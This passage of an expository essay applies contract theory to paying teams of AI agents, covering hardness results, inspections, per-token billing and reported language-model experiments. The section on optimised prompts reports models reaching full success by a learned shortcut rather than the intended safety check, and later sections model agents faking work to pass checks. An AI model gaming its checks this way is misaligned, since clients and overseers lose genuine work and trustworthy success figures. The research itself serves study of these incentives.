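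They also tested learned payments in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid and each values coins of its own colour five times as much as the other's. The learned payments produced much higher total welfare than a hand-written payment rule that cost the same.

These agents saw the offered contract before each action and had trained on many such offers. A language model that has finished training gets no reward when a client pays. It can respond to a new share only if someone tells it about the change, and its response then depends on how it treats a payoff that exists only as text.

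### A test with stated payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether AI agents respond to payment as the theory assumes, using a two-agent game. Each agent chooses from a list of options whose values it can see, but one option is secretly unsafe. In one example the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the right choice is the one worth 8. An agent cannot check its own options, but its partner can check them by paying a query cost k and can then post a warning.

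An agent that queries also gives up the chance to answer an easy question of its own, which is worth 0.35, so querying costs it 0.35 + k and mainly benefits its partner. The team succeeds only if both agents make the right final choice.

To isolate the effect of pay, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always queries, warns correctly and heeds warnings. The team then succeeds if the tested model queries and fails if it does not. Success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of that. The earlier formula for a team member's share, cost divided by marginal contribution, gives the point at which querying starts to pay:

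α = (0.35 + k) / 1 = 0.35 + k

With k = 0.10, for example, the model should query at shares above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it would earn 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by answering its own question. Both amounts include the 0.15 it gets for its correct final choice.

Malenfant tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The experiment covered 67 combinations of query cost and share, with nine costs from 0 to 0.40. Each model made 45 decisions per combination, or 3,015 in all, and answered 1,005 separate questions about which action paid more. The table shows how often each model queried.

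| Model | Share 0.05 too low | Share exactly at the boundary | Share 0.05 above | All cases where querying loses money | Mean error of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% | – |
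| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% | – |

The last column compares the predicted boundary with the share at which the model queried half the time. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time at every share, so they have no such boundary.

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. The tested shares around the boundary were 0.05 apart, so their small errors mostly reflect how they handle ties. The theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, which Feldman calls a standard convention. Opus always did this and Sol usually did, but Nemotron hardly ever did. A firm that paid Nemotron exactly the calculated share would almost never get the work, although an extra 0.05 would be enough.

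The other three models often queried when it cost them money. All three answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so this was not a mistake in arithmetic. Malenfant asked for a one-line explanation of each decision. Fable typically wrote that querying paid 0.05 less but that it would not "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Malenfant notes that such explanations fit the behaviour but do not establish its cause.

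Opus's behaviour is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. It queried in 60 of 405 cases (15%) when its share was 0.05 too low, but in 586 of 990 (59%) when its share was lower still, so raising its pay towards the boundary made it work less. Like the greedy agent described earlier, Opus could mislead a firm that tests only a few shares.

### Agents that work for too little

If agents worked without sufficient pay, much of the problem that contracts are meant to solve would disappear. In the earlier example of redundant attempts, the firm hires two agents and keeps 0.51. If the firm only had to reimburse the agents' costs, it could hire four and keep 0.7775.

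The firm would also solve a different problem, finding the set S with the highest f(S) − c(S), which is a single demand query with the costs as prices. That query is easy for gross substitutes and for supermodular f, so with willing agents, choosing a team would no longer be hard in either case. The query remains NP-hard for submodular f.

However, even if a model works hard regardless of payment, the company that runs it can limit that work. The company pays the compute bill, and it can run a cheaper model or cut the token budget if a contract doesn't cover the cost. A firm that delegates work benefits from such a model only if it runs the model itself or the provider doesn't reduce the model's effort.

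The experiment may also overstate how readily the models work without pay. Their unpaid task was to warn a partner about something unsafe, and safety training may encourage such warnings. They might not run a tedious set of tests as readily. The scripted test also doesn't show whether these models would decline wasteful work, because querying was always worth more to the team than it cost.

### From stated payoffs to actual work

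The prompts in the scripted test made the decision unusually clear by giving the payoffs as numbers and instructing the model to maximise its own. A model repairing a payment page isn't given payoffs for running or skipping the tests, so it would have to estimate them itself. The provider, not the client, usually decides what the model's instructions say about these payoffs.

Fable had worked for almost nothing beside a scripted partner, but it mostly favoured its own payoff in another version of the same game, where Malenfant replaced the script with a second copy of the model and gave each copy an equal share. It queried only 26.7% of the time at a cost of 0.10 and answered its own question 71.1% of the time. At a cost of 0.15, it queried only 5.6% of the time.

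Sol changed in the opposite direction. With equal shares, an individual agent gains from querying only up to a cost of 0.15, even if its partner is certain to query. Up to a cost of 0.30, two agents that both query are better off than two that don't. Sol still queried 70.0% of the time at 0.30, although it had never queried at a loss in the scripted test. Its query rate dropped to 4.4% at a cost of 0.40.

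Other experiments suggest that the setting matters. According to Malenfant, Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that a model's earlier alignment training can override what its immediate user wants. Kirshner and colleagues found in 2025 that language models in a repeated contracting game moved closer to equilibrium predictions when they deliberated more.

### Success without the intended effort

A payment for success also rewards agents that succeed by means other than the intended one. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt based on its past scores, to raise the score in the two-agent game. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

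In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. No prompt had mentioned this, but the optimised prompts told Muse to avoid the top option and take the second best. Malenfant then kept those prompts and changed which options were unsafe. When the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89.1% with its original prompt. When the unsafe option was always the least valuable one, the rate fell to zero, compared with 100% with the original prompt.

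Three separate runs with Opus reached 100% in the standard game. One of the resulting prompts had Opus query every time, and that prompt kept working after the change. The other two had Opus hardly query, and they failed the same way as Muse's. A client that saw only the success rate in the standard game could not have told these prompts apart.

In contract terms, the optimiser found an action missing from the principal's list. As long as the pattern held, this action was better than querying because it produced the same success at no cost. The client would lose only when conditions changed, and a contract that pays for current success gives nobody a reason to prepare for that.

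Malenfant also developed a training method that gives credit for a query only if it leads to a better result than not querying. The method compares games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can succeed in all of them. With prompts from this method, Muse queried and succeeded every time in all three versions. But the method requires replaying each game with and without the query, and a principal that cannot observe effort cannot do this.

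### Measuring the response

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes a way to measure whether an incentive has any effect. The principal changes one setting ℓ, such as a bonus, a thinking budget or a permission, and calculates the incentive elasticity:

(ΔROI / ROI) / (Δℓ / ℓ)

Return on investment (ROI) is the value of successful tasks divided by the cost of the resources used. If a 25% larger bonus raises ROI by 5%, the elasticity is 0.2. Su recommends changing the setting by about 25% on randomly chosen tasks, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing them with other tasks of similar value and difficulty.

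This is a sensible experiment, but ROI is a poor guide to whether an agent responds to pay. Suppose increasing the thinking budget by 25% raises costs by 10% and has no effect on success. ROI then falls by about 9%, so the elasticity is −0.36. The agent is responsive by Su's definition, though it may only have used more tokens.

A more useful elasticity for contracts would measure how the probability of success changes with the share, though a single test can still miss an agent's response to pay. In the original three-action example, raising the share from 0.40 to 0.50 raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.5, an elasticity of about 2.7. Raising the share by another 25%, to 0.625, has no effect on success because the next critical value is 0.8. Su advises dropping incentives whose measured elasticity cannot be distinguished from zero. A firm that followed this advice after testing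 only the second increase would drop the incentive, even though the agent does respond to pay.

Su also argues that a promise in a prompt is not a real incentive, because it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it receives. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, motivational wording had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though an experiment this size could easily miss a ten-percentage-point difference. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That shows that more computing power helps, but not that the models worked harder to earn it.

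Su's larger gains, including a rise in ROI from 7.09 to 16.67, come from a simulation in which Su programmed the agents to respond to incentives.

### What a team of learners settles into

Even if every agent responds to pay, a contract for a team may have several equilibria. In Malenfant's game with a query cost of 0.10, two agents earn 0.55 each if both query and 0.35 each if both answer their own questions. In either case, neither agent gains by switching alone. An agent that queries alone loses 0.10, so querying is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 90% sure its partner will query too.

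Pairs of Sol agents succeeded every time, and pairs of Opus agents succeeded 77.8% of the time. Pairs of Fable agents never succeeded, partly because more than half of the Fable agents broke the required output format at some stage. In teams of ten, each Sol agent still queried 96% of the time, and the team succeeded 68.9% of the time. At that query rate, the chance that all nine of an agent's colleagues query is only about 69%, well below the 90% needed to make querying worthwhile, so each agent would have earned more by answering its own question. Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% in pairs to 14.7% in teams of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded.

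These agents did not learn from one game to the next. A provider could instead adjust its agents' behaviour over thousands of jobs. Many learning methods guarantee that, in the long run, an agent does at least as well on average as it would have with any one fixed choice of actions. If every agent learns this way, the frequencies of their combined choices approach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

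To define it, let S be the combined set of actions on a randomly chosen job, S_i agent i's own part and S_−i everyone else's. For every agent i and every fixed choice T_i, the following must hold on average over the jobs:

α_i f(S) − c(S_i) ≥ α_i f(S_−i and T_i together) − c(T_i)

Such an equilibrium can be much worse for the firm than the ones considered so far. Suppose, as before, that two agents make redundant attempts at a repair. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and costs 0.04, and the firm promises each agent a share of 0.1. If the agents' behaviour is fixed, then in every equilibrium one agent works and the other is idle, and the firm keeps 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

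But the agents could also both be idle on 40% of jobs and take turns on the rest. Each then earns 0.018 per job on average. It would earn 0.0175 by always working and 0.015 by never working, so neither agent would gain by switching to one of those fixed choices. The job succeeds only 30% of the time, and the firm keeps 0.24.

### Doubling the shares

The firm can protect itself by paying more. At a share slightly above 0.16, each agent in this example gains by working even if the other works too, so both work whatever they have learned. The doubling lemma, introduced earlier, generalises this to any submodular f. In the simplest case, in which each agent either works or doesn't, the proof starts from a team S that is willing to work at the original shares:

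1. The firm doubles the shares, and the agents reach some new equilibrium. Consider each member of S that is now idle. At its original share, its contribution to S was worth at least its cost.
2. It stays idle although its share is now twice as large. Joining in would therefore add at most half of what it contributed to S.
3. When f is submodular, the members' contributions to S total at most f(S). The amounts that the idle members would each add now total at most half of f(S).
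4. Bringing all the idle members back would add no more than this total, and would raise the probability of success to at least f(S). The new equilibrium must therefore already achieve at least half of f(S).

The original version in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* adds a tiny amount to every doubled share. Feldman and colleagues proved that exact doubling is enough if the original plan assigns no work to agents who receive no share.

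Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, extended the lemma to teams that learn. If the firm multiplies every share by γ and adds a tiny amount, every coarse correlated equilibrium achieves, on average, at least

½ (1 − 1/γ) × f(S)

Doubling therefore guarantees only a quarter of f(S), compared with half when behaviour is fixed. A larger γ guarantees more success but costs the firm more. If the original shares total 10%, the firm does best to set γ at about 3.2, which guarantees that it keeps at least 23% of f(S), compared with 90% if the agents had followed the original plan.

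A firm that already promises agents more than half of the value can't double their shares, because the total would exceed the whole value. Dütting and colleagues give a fast algorithm for modifying any contract that has an equilibrium in fixed actions. If f is submodular, every coarse correlated equilibrium of the modified contract earns the firm at least a constant fraction of what it would have earned in the original equilibrium.

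They also asked whether a firm could do much better by aiming for one of these more complicated equilibria. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan conjectured in 2010 that, for submodular f, letting agents randomise independently improves the best result by at most a constant factor. Dütting and colleagues proved this for all XOS functions and for coarse correlated equilibria as well, although the factor in their proof can be as large as 112. Together, the two results show that a firm with a submodular job can quickly find a contract within a constant factor of the best, whichever of these equilibria its agents reach.

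### Where the guarantee fails

The protection against bad equilibria does not extend to all XOS functions. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* gives examples in which every contract has an equilibrium that is far worse for the firm than the best one, even if the agents' behaviour is fixed.

For subadditive f, the firm can also lose a large factor by considering only fixed behaviour. In an example by Dütting and colleagues, 2n agents each have a cost of 2/(3n), and two more work for free. The actions of the two free agents determine which half of the others contribute 1 each and which half contribute 2 each. To get everyone to work, the firm has to promise shares totalling 2/3 to the agents who contribute 1 and 1/3 to those who contribute 2, which leaves it nothing.

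If each free agent decides by coin toss, everyone else contributes 1.5 on average. The shares then total only 8/9, so the firm keeps a ninth of the reward, which grows with √n. With fixed behaviour, by contrast, the firm's profit never exceeds 6.5, however large the team.

When the agents' work is complementary and each agent either works or doesn't, no coarse correlated equilibrium earns the firm more than the best equilibrium in fixed actions. But the team may settle on a worse equilibrium, and doubling the shares may not prevent this. In the earlier three-stage pipeline, even at twice the original share of 0.154, an agent whose colleagues are idle would gain only about 0.03 from working, less than the 0.05 cost, so all three may still stay idle.

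To rule this out, the firm has to pay one agent a share of 0.5, enough for it to work alone. A second agent needs 0.278 and a third 0.154. The shares total about 0.93, and the firm keeps 0.05, less than the 0.125 it gets by paying nobody.

An agent that works without sufficient pay would be especially valuable here. If one of the three always worked and the firm reimbursed its cost, shares of 0.278 and 0.154 would be enough to get the other two to work, and the firm would keep about 0.36. In Malenfant's game without scripted partners, Sol came closest to this behavior when query costs were low. Fable, the most willing model in the scripted test, was far from it.

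## Paying for parts that can be checked separately

The theorems about teams assume that the firm sees only whether the whole job succeeds, but AI agents often leave more evidence. The firm can run a repaired program's own tests, compare converted records with the originals, and check logs to see which steps an agent completed. If the firm can pay each agent for its own result, an agent's expected pay no longer depends on its colleagues, and much of the hardness of choosing a team disappears.

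### Fixed prices

Suppose agent i's part passes a check with probability p_i if the agent works and q_i if it doesn't, whatever the other agents do. The firm pays t_i when the part passes. The agent works as long as

t_i × (p_i − q_i) ≥ c_i

so the smallest sufficient payment is c_i/(p_i − q_i). The part passes with probability p_i, which makes the firm's expected bill for that agent

price_i = p_i c_i / (p_i − q_i)

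The set S does not appear in this formula. The firm therefore keeps, on average,

f(S) − sum of the prices in S

and the set that maximises this is the answer to a single demand query. Agents that worked without sufficient pay led to the same problem, with their costs as the prices. Here an agent's price exceeds its cost if an idle agent sometimes passes the check.

The derivation assumes that checks are free and reliable, that each agent's result depends only on its own effort, and that the firm pays for a passed part even when the whole job fails. It also assumes that f reflects only the results the firm checks.

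*Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) analyses a general version in which each agent has several actions and several possible results. It calculates the lowest expected payment that induces each action. The firm then chooses one action per agent to maximise its expected reward minus these payments. Because the agents' results are independent in this model, the firm gains nothing by tying one agent's pay to another's result. If the same chance events affect several agents, comparing their results can help the firm set pay.

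The table covers the case where each agent either works or shirks and the firm can make only value queries. If the firm could make demand queries, every entry in the last column would be exact.

| Class of f | Firm sees only the joint result | Firm sees each agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | FPTAS, but the exact optimum is NP-hard | Exact |
| Gross substitutes | Factor of 2.311, but no PTAS unless P = NP | Exact |
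| Submodular | Factor of 2.311, but no PTAS | No factor much below n, unless P = NP |
| Supermodular | No constant factor, unless P = NP | Exact |

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that when the agents' results are complements, guaranteeing any constant-factor approximation is NP-hard. This doesn't contradict the last row, because their agents choose among several actions, and a more expensive action need not produce better results. The proof works even if every payment is zero, so the difficulty lies in finding actions that fit together. They also show that a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum when more expensive actions always make good results more likely. Agents that can only work or shirk meet this condition as long as working raises the chance of passing.

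When f is submodular, choosing which agents to hire can be computationally hard. Suppose each agent checks ten items, each item is worth 1 to the firm, no item is on more than two agents' lists, and each agent's price is 9. The firm's profit is then the number of agents it hires minus the number of items that two of them share. It should hire the largest group in which no two agents share an item. This is the independent-set problem, on which Castiglioni and colleagues base their proof. As in many earlier proofs, the margins are thin, with nine tenths of the value going to the agents. To rule out approximation factors close to n, this construction needs much longer lists and even thinner margins.

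In the submodular problem, a firm that can check parts separately can still ignore those results and get at least 43% of the best profit available from paying on the joint result. The best contract that uses the separate checks may be far more profitable, but no fast algorithm can approximate that higher profit. Castiglioni and colleagues do give an algorithm that guarantees about 63% of the best contract's expected reward, minus all of that contract's payments and a small error. If the best contract produces an expected reward of 0.9 and pays out 0.2, the algorithm guarantees a profit of about 0.37, compared with the best contract's 0.70. If the best contract pays out 0.6 instead, the algorithm doesn't guarantee any profit.

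Separate results also reduce the number of test runs needed. To set prices for ten agents, the firm needs twenty pass rates, one with effort and one without for each agent. At 385 runs per rate, that takes 7,700 runs, compared with about 394,000 for testing every possible team. If the firm knows how the parts combine, for example that every stage must pass, it can calculate f from the same rates.

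### The two examples again

In the earlier example of redundant attempts, each repair attempt costs the agent 0.04 and works with probability 0.5. An idle agent never produces a working repair, so paying 0.08 for each working repair is enough to motivate an attempt. The expected payment per attempt is 0.04, the same as the agent's cost.

| Agents working | Expected pay per agent, joint result | Expected pay per agent, own result | Firm keeps, joint result | Firm keeps, own result |
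|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −1.46 | 0.7775 |

The firm now hires four agents and keeps about 0.78, the entire surplus, instead of 0.51. A fifth agent would lower its profit to 0.77. The firm sometimes pays for several working repairs when it needs only one. It could instead pay a single prize of about 0.171 for one working repair chosen at random, which also costs 0.16 on average.

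In the pipeline, effort costs 0.05 and raises a stage's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. Paying 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 for each passed stage costs the firm an expected 0.1125 per stage. The firm paid the same expected amount per stage when it saw only the joint result, so it still keeps 0.39 when all three agents work.

Paying for each part separately removes the equilibrium in which everyone shirks. Each agent's best choice no longer depends on what the others do, and a payment slightly above 0.125 makes effort the only sensible option. Under joint pay, ruling out that equilibrium left the firm with only 0.05.

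Both results follow from how much a success reveals about an agent's effort. Let r be the probability of the result the firm pays for if the agent shirks, divided by its probability if the agent works. The agent's expected pay is then

c / (1 − r)

With four redundant attempts, the job succeeds with probability 0.9375 if all four agents work and 0.875 if one stops. The ratio of the second probability to the first, r, is therefore 0.93, and each agent's expected pay is 0.60. If r is calculated from the agent's own result instead, it is zero. In the pipeline, the other stages multiply both probabilities by the same amount, so r is 0.5/0.9 for both the stage and the whole job.

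When one company runs the whole pipeline, paying it separately for each stage can be a mistake. Paying it 0.125 for each passed stage costs the firm 0.34 on average. Paying it a share of about 0.25 only if every stage passes induces the same effort for 0.18, because the company loses the whole reward if any stage fails.

### When checking costs money

A good check may need a human reviewer or a long test run. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues give the example of generated code, which a client can compile at almost no cost before deciding whether to pay an expert to read it. They also show that expensive checks can use up all the profit. Suppose a service can create a value of 2 at a cost of 1, a free check gives the same result whether or not the service does the work, and an inspection costs 1. To get the work done, the client must pay 1 to the service and 1 for the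 inspection, so it keeps nothing.

In a later version of that study, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig and colleagues calculate the best contracts for two sets of benchmark data. The first, AlpacaEval, has 805 prompts, which the service can answer with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The client can also pay $0.30 to have a person compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that the person prefers is worth $2 to the client.

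Under the best contract, the client pays $0.03 for any long answer without inspecting it, inspects every short answer, and pays $0.47 for a short answer if the reviewer prefers it. The service then uses GPT-4o and the client keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt. The client could keep about $0.88 by paying almost nothing, since the service would then use GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time.

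The second data set is SWE-bench, where models repair faults in real software. GPT-5 fixed 65% of 500 faults for about $140, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% for about $18. Because the models are so close in quality, a client that judged the service on one randomly chosen fault would need an expected payment of about $1,530 to make GPT-5 worth running. If the client tested ten faults and paid only when the service had fixed them all, the expected payment would drop to about $217.

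Tests also cost money, so the client must decide when to run more. If the client starts with two tests and holds eight in reserve, the best policy is to run the extra tests after two passes if tests are cheap, after two failures if they cost more, and never if they are very expensive. At an assumed $125 per test, the best design has three initial tests and 17 in reserve. In both cases, Saig and colleagues worked from benchmark results and did not pay a provider under these contracts.

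Finding the best adaptive contract is computationally easy if the service chooses among a fixed number of models, as it does here. If the number of possible actions is unlimited, even approximating the best contract within any constant factor is NP-hard, because the client must decide which of many first signals to follow with a second inspection.

### Random inspection

A client can save money by inspecting at random. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies inspections that reveal what the agent did. In its example, doing nothing is free for the agent and succeeds 10% of the time, moderate work costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time, and thorough work costs 0.35 and always succeeds. Checking whether the work was thorough costs the client 0.10, and the client pays the agent nothing if the check shows it wasn't.

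| Inspection | Payment for success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| One time in three | 0.375 | 0.592 |

Ezra and colleagues give a higher figure of 0.607 for inspecting three times in seven at a payment of 0.35. But on those terms the agent would earn 0.02 by doing nothing and zero by working thoroughly. The last row of the table uses terms under which doing nothing doesn't earn more than thorough work.

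The paper also proves that a principal can compute the best random scheme quickly if inspection costs are submodular, for example when one monitoring tool covers several actions. If the costs are XOS, finding that scheme takes exponentially many queries.

In these results, the principal can only withhold a promised payment. If it could also pay extra after an inspection, there would be no best contract, because inspecting less often and paying more would always be slightly better. For example, the principal could inspect one job in a thousand, paying 350 if it inspected and found thorough work, and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay would be 0.35, inspections would cost almost nothing, and the principal would keep 0.6499. Inspecting one job in a million and paying 350,000 would leave the principal with slightly more. No real client could promise such payments, and few providers would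 accept them.

Saig and colleagues found the same problem when inspection reveals better evidence about quality rather than the action itself. They show that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that inspection may only reduce the payment. The second is that the client cannot commit to a probability of inspecting and must be willing to inspect when the time comes. In one of their examples, inspecting by a fixed rule costs the client 6.6 in payments and inspections. Random inspection lowers this to 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second. Without either restriction, the client can bring the cost as close to 6 as it likes but can never reach 6.

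Rare, large payments also cause trouble when the firm does not know its agents' costs and skills. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) study how a firm should assign tasks to agents that report their own costs and skills. With one task, an agent's incentives depend only on its cost divided by its probability of success, which is the payment at which it becomes willing to work. This makes the best mechanism easy to compute. With N agents, each of K possible types, the firm earns at least 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it knew every agent's type, and in the worst case it cannot do much better.

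Bollini and colleagues construct a case with two tasks, two agents and two types for each agent in which no mechanism is best, because the firm can always gain by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them. When the number of agents is fixed, a fast algorithm can still get as close as desired to the limit of what the firm can gain.

### Clients who can leave

Many clients subscribe to AI services or pay as they go, and can leave at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that this freedom to leave can undermine payment by results. They use leaderboard figures for 50 software tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% for $27.03 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% for $8.05.

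Suppose the client pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider receives one payment whichever model it runs. Getting that success costs it $0.89 on average with Opus and $0.32 with Sonnet, so it prefers Sonnet however large the payment is. For a fixed number of tasks, the cheapest contract pays only if every task succeeds. That contract fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and saves money by running Sonnet, the weaker model.

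Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that works for every rule the client might use to decide when to leave, with the smallest possible maximum payment. Let p and q be the success rates of the promised model and the cheaper one. When the client leaves, it calculates the likelihood ratio

(q/p)^passes × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^failures

and pays a fixed sum if the ratio is at most 1, meaning that the results are at least as likely under the promised model. For Opus and Sonnet, the provider gets paid if about 56% of the tasks succeeded, or at least 14 out of 25.

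The fixed sum must be at least the provider's saving from cheating divided by how much cheating lowers its chance of being paid. If the client is certain to leave after one task, the minimum is $0.38/0.11, or about $3.45, although the task costs only $0.54 to do. For exactly 25 tasks, the minimum is about $22.60, and the expected payment is $17.30 for work that costs $13.50. The sum must be larger still if the client might leave at any point.

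A client's leaving early can also hurt honest providers. With 25 tasks, a provider that runs Opus as promised still misses the target 23% of the time. The client can apply a more lenient test and pay a larger sum, but only within limits. If the client might leave after one task, it must withhold payment when that task fails, because otherwise the provider would get paid whatever it did. Opus fails 39% of single tasks, so an honest provider would go unpaid that often if the client left after one. A step in the contract can also cover a month's work, which makes each result more informative.

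These contracts can be computed efficiently. With only six tasks there are about 210 billion possible rules for leaving, but an algorithm that works backwards from the last task finds the worst one in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of tasks.

The contract compares only two ways of running the service, so it is not guaranteed to deter others. In one test, however, a contract written to ensure the use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7 also deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard.

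### Paying per token

Velasevic and colleagues point out that a provider paid only by time always does better by running the cheaper model, since its income is the same whichever model it runs. Payment per token has the same problem when the client cannot tell which model produced the tokens. If the price of a token exceeds the cost of generating it, the provider also earns more from a long wrong answer than from a short correct one.

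The client also relies on the provider to count the tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, note that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four and charge twice as much. The client receives the same word either way, so it cannot prove that it was overcharged.

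Requiring providers to reveal how likely each token was would expose implausible splits. Finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but that gives the client little protection because a provider can overcharge without finding it. Artola Velasco and colleagues built a fast method that finds longer plausible splits and brings in more money than it costs to run. They prove that if each token has its own price, the only way to remove the incentive to overcount is to make that price proportional to the token's number of characters. Charging per character stops the miscounting, but the client still pays for length instead of correct work.

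### Working to the test

Paying for separate results gives agents a reason to produce whatever the check measures. In a 1991 article, Holmström and Milgrom argued that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw an agent's attention away from another task that is hard to measure. For example, a teacher paid for test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that a principal may do better with weak incentives or a fixed wage, even if it can measure one task perfectly.

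Their argument assumes that the tasks compete for the agent's attention. An AI service can often buy more computing, so a bonus for passing tests doesn't necessarily make it more expensive to write clear documentation. In the basic contract model, the total cost is the sum of the tasks' separate costs, and the bonus has no effect on the documentation unless the two tasks interact through f. The tasks do compete if the service has a fixed token budget or a deadline.

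More computation does not stop an agent from satisfying the check without doing the work, as the optimised prompts in Malenfant's experiments did. Suppose each agent in the pipeline can write code just to pass its stage's check. The code costs the agent 0.01 to write and passes 95% of the time, but the stage is right only half the time. At 0.125 per pass, the agent earns 0.0625 from real effort and 0.109 from cheating. Raising the payment widens the gap. If all three agents cheat, the firm pays out 0.36 for a job that succeeds an eighth of the time, and loses 0.23.

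Joint pay avoids this weakness. Faking a stage costs an agent 0.01 more than doing it carelessly and is no more likely to produce a correct result, so all three agents can still settle on real effort at the original shares of 0.154. But joint pay also brings back the equilibrium in which nobody works.

Random inspection can deter an agent from faking work when each part is paid for separately. If the firm inspects two stages in five at random and withholds payment when it finds faked work, the fake earns the agent only 0.061, and real effort is again the best choice at 0.125 per pass. The firm then makes an average of 1.2 inspections per job, which is worthwhile if an inspection is cheap compared with the 0.39 at stake. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a related case in which an inspection reveals only one of the two dimensions of an agent's action.

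The AlpacaEval contract shows how easily a measure can go wrong. Saig and colleagues treat answer length as a fixed property of each model, but a provider can instruct its model to be brief. If short answers kept the quality they had in the data, a provider that ran GPT-4o and always answered briefly would earn about $0.21 per answer instead of $0.05. The client would have to inspect every answer, and the client's profit would drop from $1.00 to about $0.40.

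Holmström and Milgrom also proposed putting measurable tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A firm could pay one agent for each passed test and hire a second on a fixed fee to review the code that the tests do not cover. A fixed fee does not reward an agent's supplier for careful work, so the second agent would have to be a model the firm runs itself or one that works carefully without being paid for results.

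## When worst-case results mislead about actual jobs

The fifth premise of the argument from hardness is that actual jobs resemble the hard cases. The hardness theorems cannot establish this, because they show only that every fast algorithm does badly on some job. They also do not imply that good contracts don't exist. Even the hard jobs have a best contract, but it is hard to find.

Hardness proofs based on counting queries establish somewhat more. They typically use a family of jobs that differ only in a hidden set of agents or actions. The set is drawn at random, and any fast algorithm fails on almost every draw, so a typical job in the family is hard. But a real firm usually has some clue about the hidden set, such as knowing that two services have worked well together before.

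### A contract that works at a single point

In the two-agent gross-substitutes job that Ezra and colleagues constructed, the best equilibrium exists at only one exact pair of shares. In one version, agent 1 has a major action and 64 minor ones. Agent 2 has a main action that costs 2 and a side action that costs 1, and the whole job is worth about 9,400 in the same units.

The best contract pays agent 1 exactly one third of the value and agent 2 about a thousandth. The firm needs agent 1 to take the major action and one hidden set of 32 minor actions, while agent 2 takes only the main action. But at these shares, agent 1 earns the same from any of the about 3.6 × 10^18 sets of 32 or 33 minor actions, and agent 2 earns the same from the main action, the side action or both.

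With this contract, the firm keeps 59% of the job's full value. If it ignored agent 1 and paid only agent 2, it would keep 54% without any search. The firm would lose about 8% of the best profit by doing this.

A small error in one cost removes the difficulty altogether:

- If the side action costs 0.2% more than in the construction, there is a narrow range of shares at which agent 2 prefers the main action alone, whichever 32 or 33 minor actions agent 1 takes. The firm can then pay agent 1 slightly more than a third and keep 59% without finding the hidden set.
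- If the side action costs slightly less, no contract makes agent 2 take only the main action while agent 1 takes the major one. The 59% is then out of reach for everyone, and paying agent 2 alone earns at least 95% of the best profit that remains.

Random errors in the costs of the minor actions have a similar effect. Agent 1 would take the lowest-cost ones, and the chance that these form the hidden set is about one in 10^18.

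Smoothed analysis does this test systematically. It starts with the worst job an opponent could devise, changes the numbers by small random amounts, and measures how well an algorithm does on average. The calculation above covers only one family of jobs, so it does not show that contract problems in general become easy after small errors.

Ezra and colleagues' proof for weighted matroid rank functions, which relies on colouring items red or blue, is more robust to errors in the costs. Every colouring gives an equilibrium at any pair of shares between 25% and 30%, and the agents' preferences are strong enough that cost errors of a few per cent don't change them. The job is still hard with such errors, but less than 0.4% of the firm's profit depends on the colouring.

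### Jobs with ordinary numbers

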